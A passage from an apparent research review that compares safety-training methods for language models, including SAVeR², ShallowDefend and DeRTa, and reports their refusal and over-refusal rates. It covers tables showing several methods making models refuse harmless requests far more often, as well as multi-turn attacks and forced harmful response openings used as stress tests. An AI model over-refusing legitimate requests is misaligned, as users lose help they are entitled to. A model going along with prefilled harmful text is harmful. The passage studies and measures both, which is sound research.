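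The flag also worked in conversations longer than any in training. Training included only single exchanges, but the flag's probability did not decline when a harmful request came after several harmless turns, in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. The flag therefore didn't depend on distance from the start of the conversation.

The flag's behaviour during refusals favours the spread cue. When training included the positions right after the request, the flag also became more probable during refusals, which contain nothing harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that this training makes the flag depend strongly on the prompt. They left out the first positions for two of the three models to reduce the effect. When those positions are included, the flag marks harmful requests as much as harmful answers.

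The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. Xhonneux and colleagues measured it on 159 harmless prompts, 40 of which have the same sentence forms as the harmful prompts. Those 40 are a useful control for sentence form, but unlike XSTest, they don't test harmless requests that contain alarming words.

### Reasoning about the request first

Reasoning models can write down a judgment of harm before they act on it. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned such models on 100 examples of safety reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with four rewards. GPT-4o scored whether the reasoning assessed the request's safety, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content, whether they agreed with each other, and whether the answer offered useful advice. The training also removed any part of the safety gradient that would make the model worse at mathematics, coding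 or similar tasks.

One of Sun and colleagues' benchmarks scores a model's reasoning about risk separately from the safety of its answer. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They ran GRPO and PPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, with a single reward for safe responses.

| Training | Safe answers | Sound reasoning about risk |
|---|---|---|
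| None | 71.75% | 24.62% |
| Single reward, GRPO | 98.75% | 27.25% |
| Single reward, PPO | 97.38% | 46.00% |
| Four rewards | 98.88% | 77.92% |

With GRPO and a single reward, the model gave safe answers almost every time, but its reasoning about the risk hardly improved. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned why a request is harmful. Using four rewards improved the reasoning greatly, but it also trained the model to write the kind of assessment that the benchmark scores. Removing the reward for the assessment lowered the share of safe responses to one set of disguised requests from 98.4% to 89.6%, which is better evidence that the assessment matters.

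Sun and colleagues regard the model's sustained KL divergence from its base on harmful requests as a sign of deep alignment. But a model that has learned to write a structured safety assessment will differ from its base throughout the response, however it decides whether to refuse. The divergence shows how far into the response the training affects the output. A model that relied on a cue spread across token positions, rather than on a representation of harm, could diverge in the same way.

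Over-refusal was again high at first, rising from 4.67% in the original model to 47.67% on average across three sets of harmless requests. Sun and colleagues then added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training and rewarded the model for explaining why they were acceptable and answering them. Over-refusal fell to 22.33%, still nearly five times the original rate, while the average safety score fell only from 98.99% to 96.05%.

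Ma and colleagues accept that an early decision controls the rest of the response and try to improve that decision. In ShallowDefend, the model writes an assessment and a decision before its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it when its final decision is to refuse a harmful conversation or comply with a harmless one. The harmless training conversations resemble the harmful ones in form and length, so the model can't use either to tell them apart. A second version uses another model to judge the reply and allows a third decision, to redirect the user safely.

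With the simpler reward, the average share of safe responses to attacks spread over several turns rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. On a second set of harmless requests, over-refusal rose to more than 50% in both models.

If understanding the user's intent were doing most of the work, removing the assessment should have hurt safety most. Removing the decision did far more damage. Without it, the model did worse against human attackers than the original model, even though it still wrote an assessment. Removing the assessment cost much less safety, and Ma and colleagues report that its main effect was to place refusals less precisely. (They say that over-refusal rose as a result, but also that the model refused less overall.)

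Training changed more than the decision itself. When forced to decide "comply", the untrained models mostly gave harmful replies, while the trained ones remained much safer. But when the experimenters forced a refusal decision followed by the first words of a harmful reply, training helped less. In Llama, the protection gradually weakened as they added more of those words, and in Qwen3, training added little protection. The explicit assessment thus improved the early decision more than it improved the model's ability to recover later.

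### False refusals at the start and in the middle

Four of these methods have published results on the harmless XSTest requests, which allow a rough comparison of how much each one increases unnecessary refusals. The "before" figure for DeRTa comes from a model with ordinary safety training, and the others come from the original chat or reasoning model.

| Method and model | Over-refusal before | After | After adding borderline examples |
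|---|---|---|---|
| DeRTa, Llama-3-70B | 18.8% | 64.0% | 18.0% |
| SAVeR², distilled 7B | 3% | 42% | 10% |
| ShallowDefend, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.0% | 20.4% | – |
| ShallowDefend, Qwen3-8B | 7.2% | 26.4% | – |
| HARC, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 3.5% | – |
| HARC, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.1% | 2.6% | – |

Over-refusal rose sharply with both SAVeR² and DeRTa, even though SAVeR² makes the model reason about harm before it answers. The problem therefore can't be limited to training that repeats "sorry" at every token. In both cases, adding borderline examples removed most of the increase but slightly reduced safety. The models could evidently learn to distinguish harmful requests from borderline ones, but not from harmful examples alone. This resembles the earlier finding that rationales naming the requested action reduce over-refusal, since both kinds of data make a model attend to what the user is asking for.

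XSTest can't fully test whether a model has learned to react to alarming words at every position, because it varies only the request. Such a model should also break off in the middle of harmless answers when those words appear. Researchers could look for this by asking innocent questions whose proper answers contain alarming words. For example, a good answer to a question about the history of Dresden will mention the bombing of 1945.

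Experimenters could also pair a harmless request with a forced harmful opening to the model's response. A model that had learned to assess only the request would continue, while one that also assessed its own text for harm should stop. They would need a second forced opening, with the same alarming words but a harmless meaning, to check that the words alone did not make the model stop.
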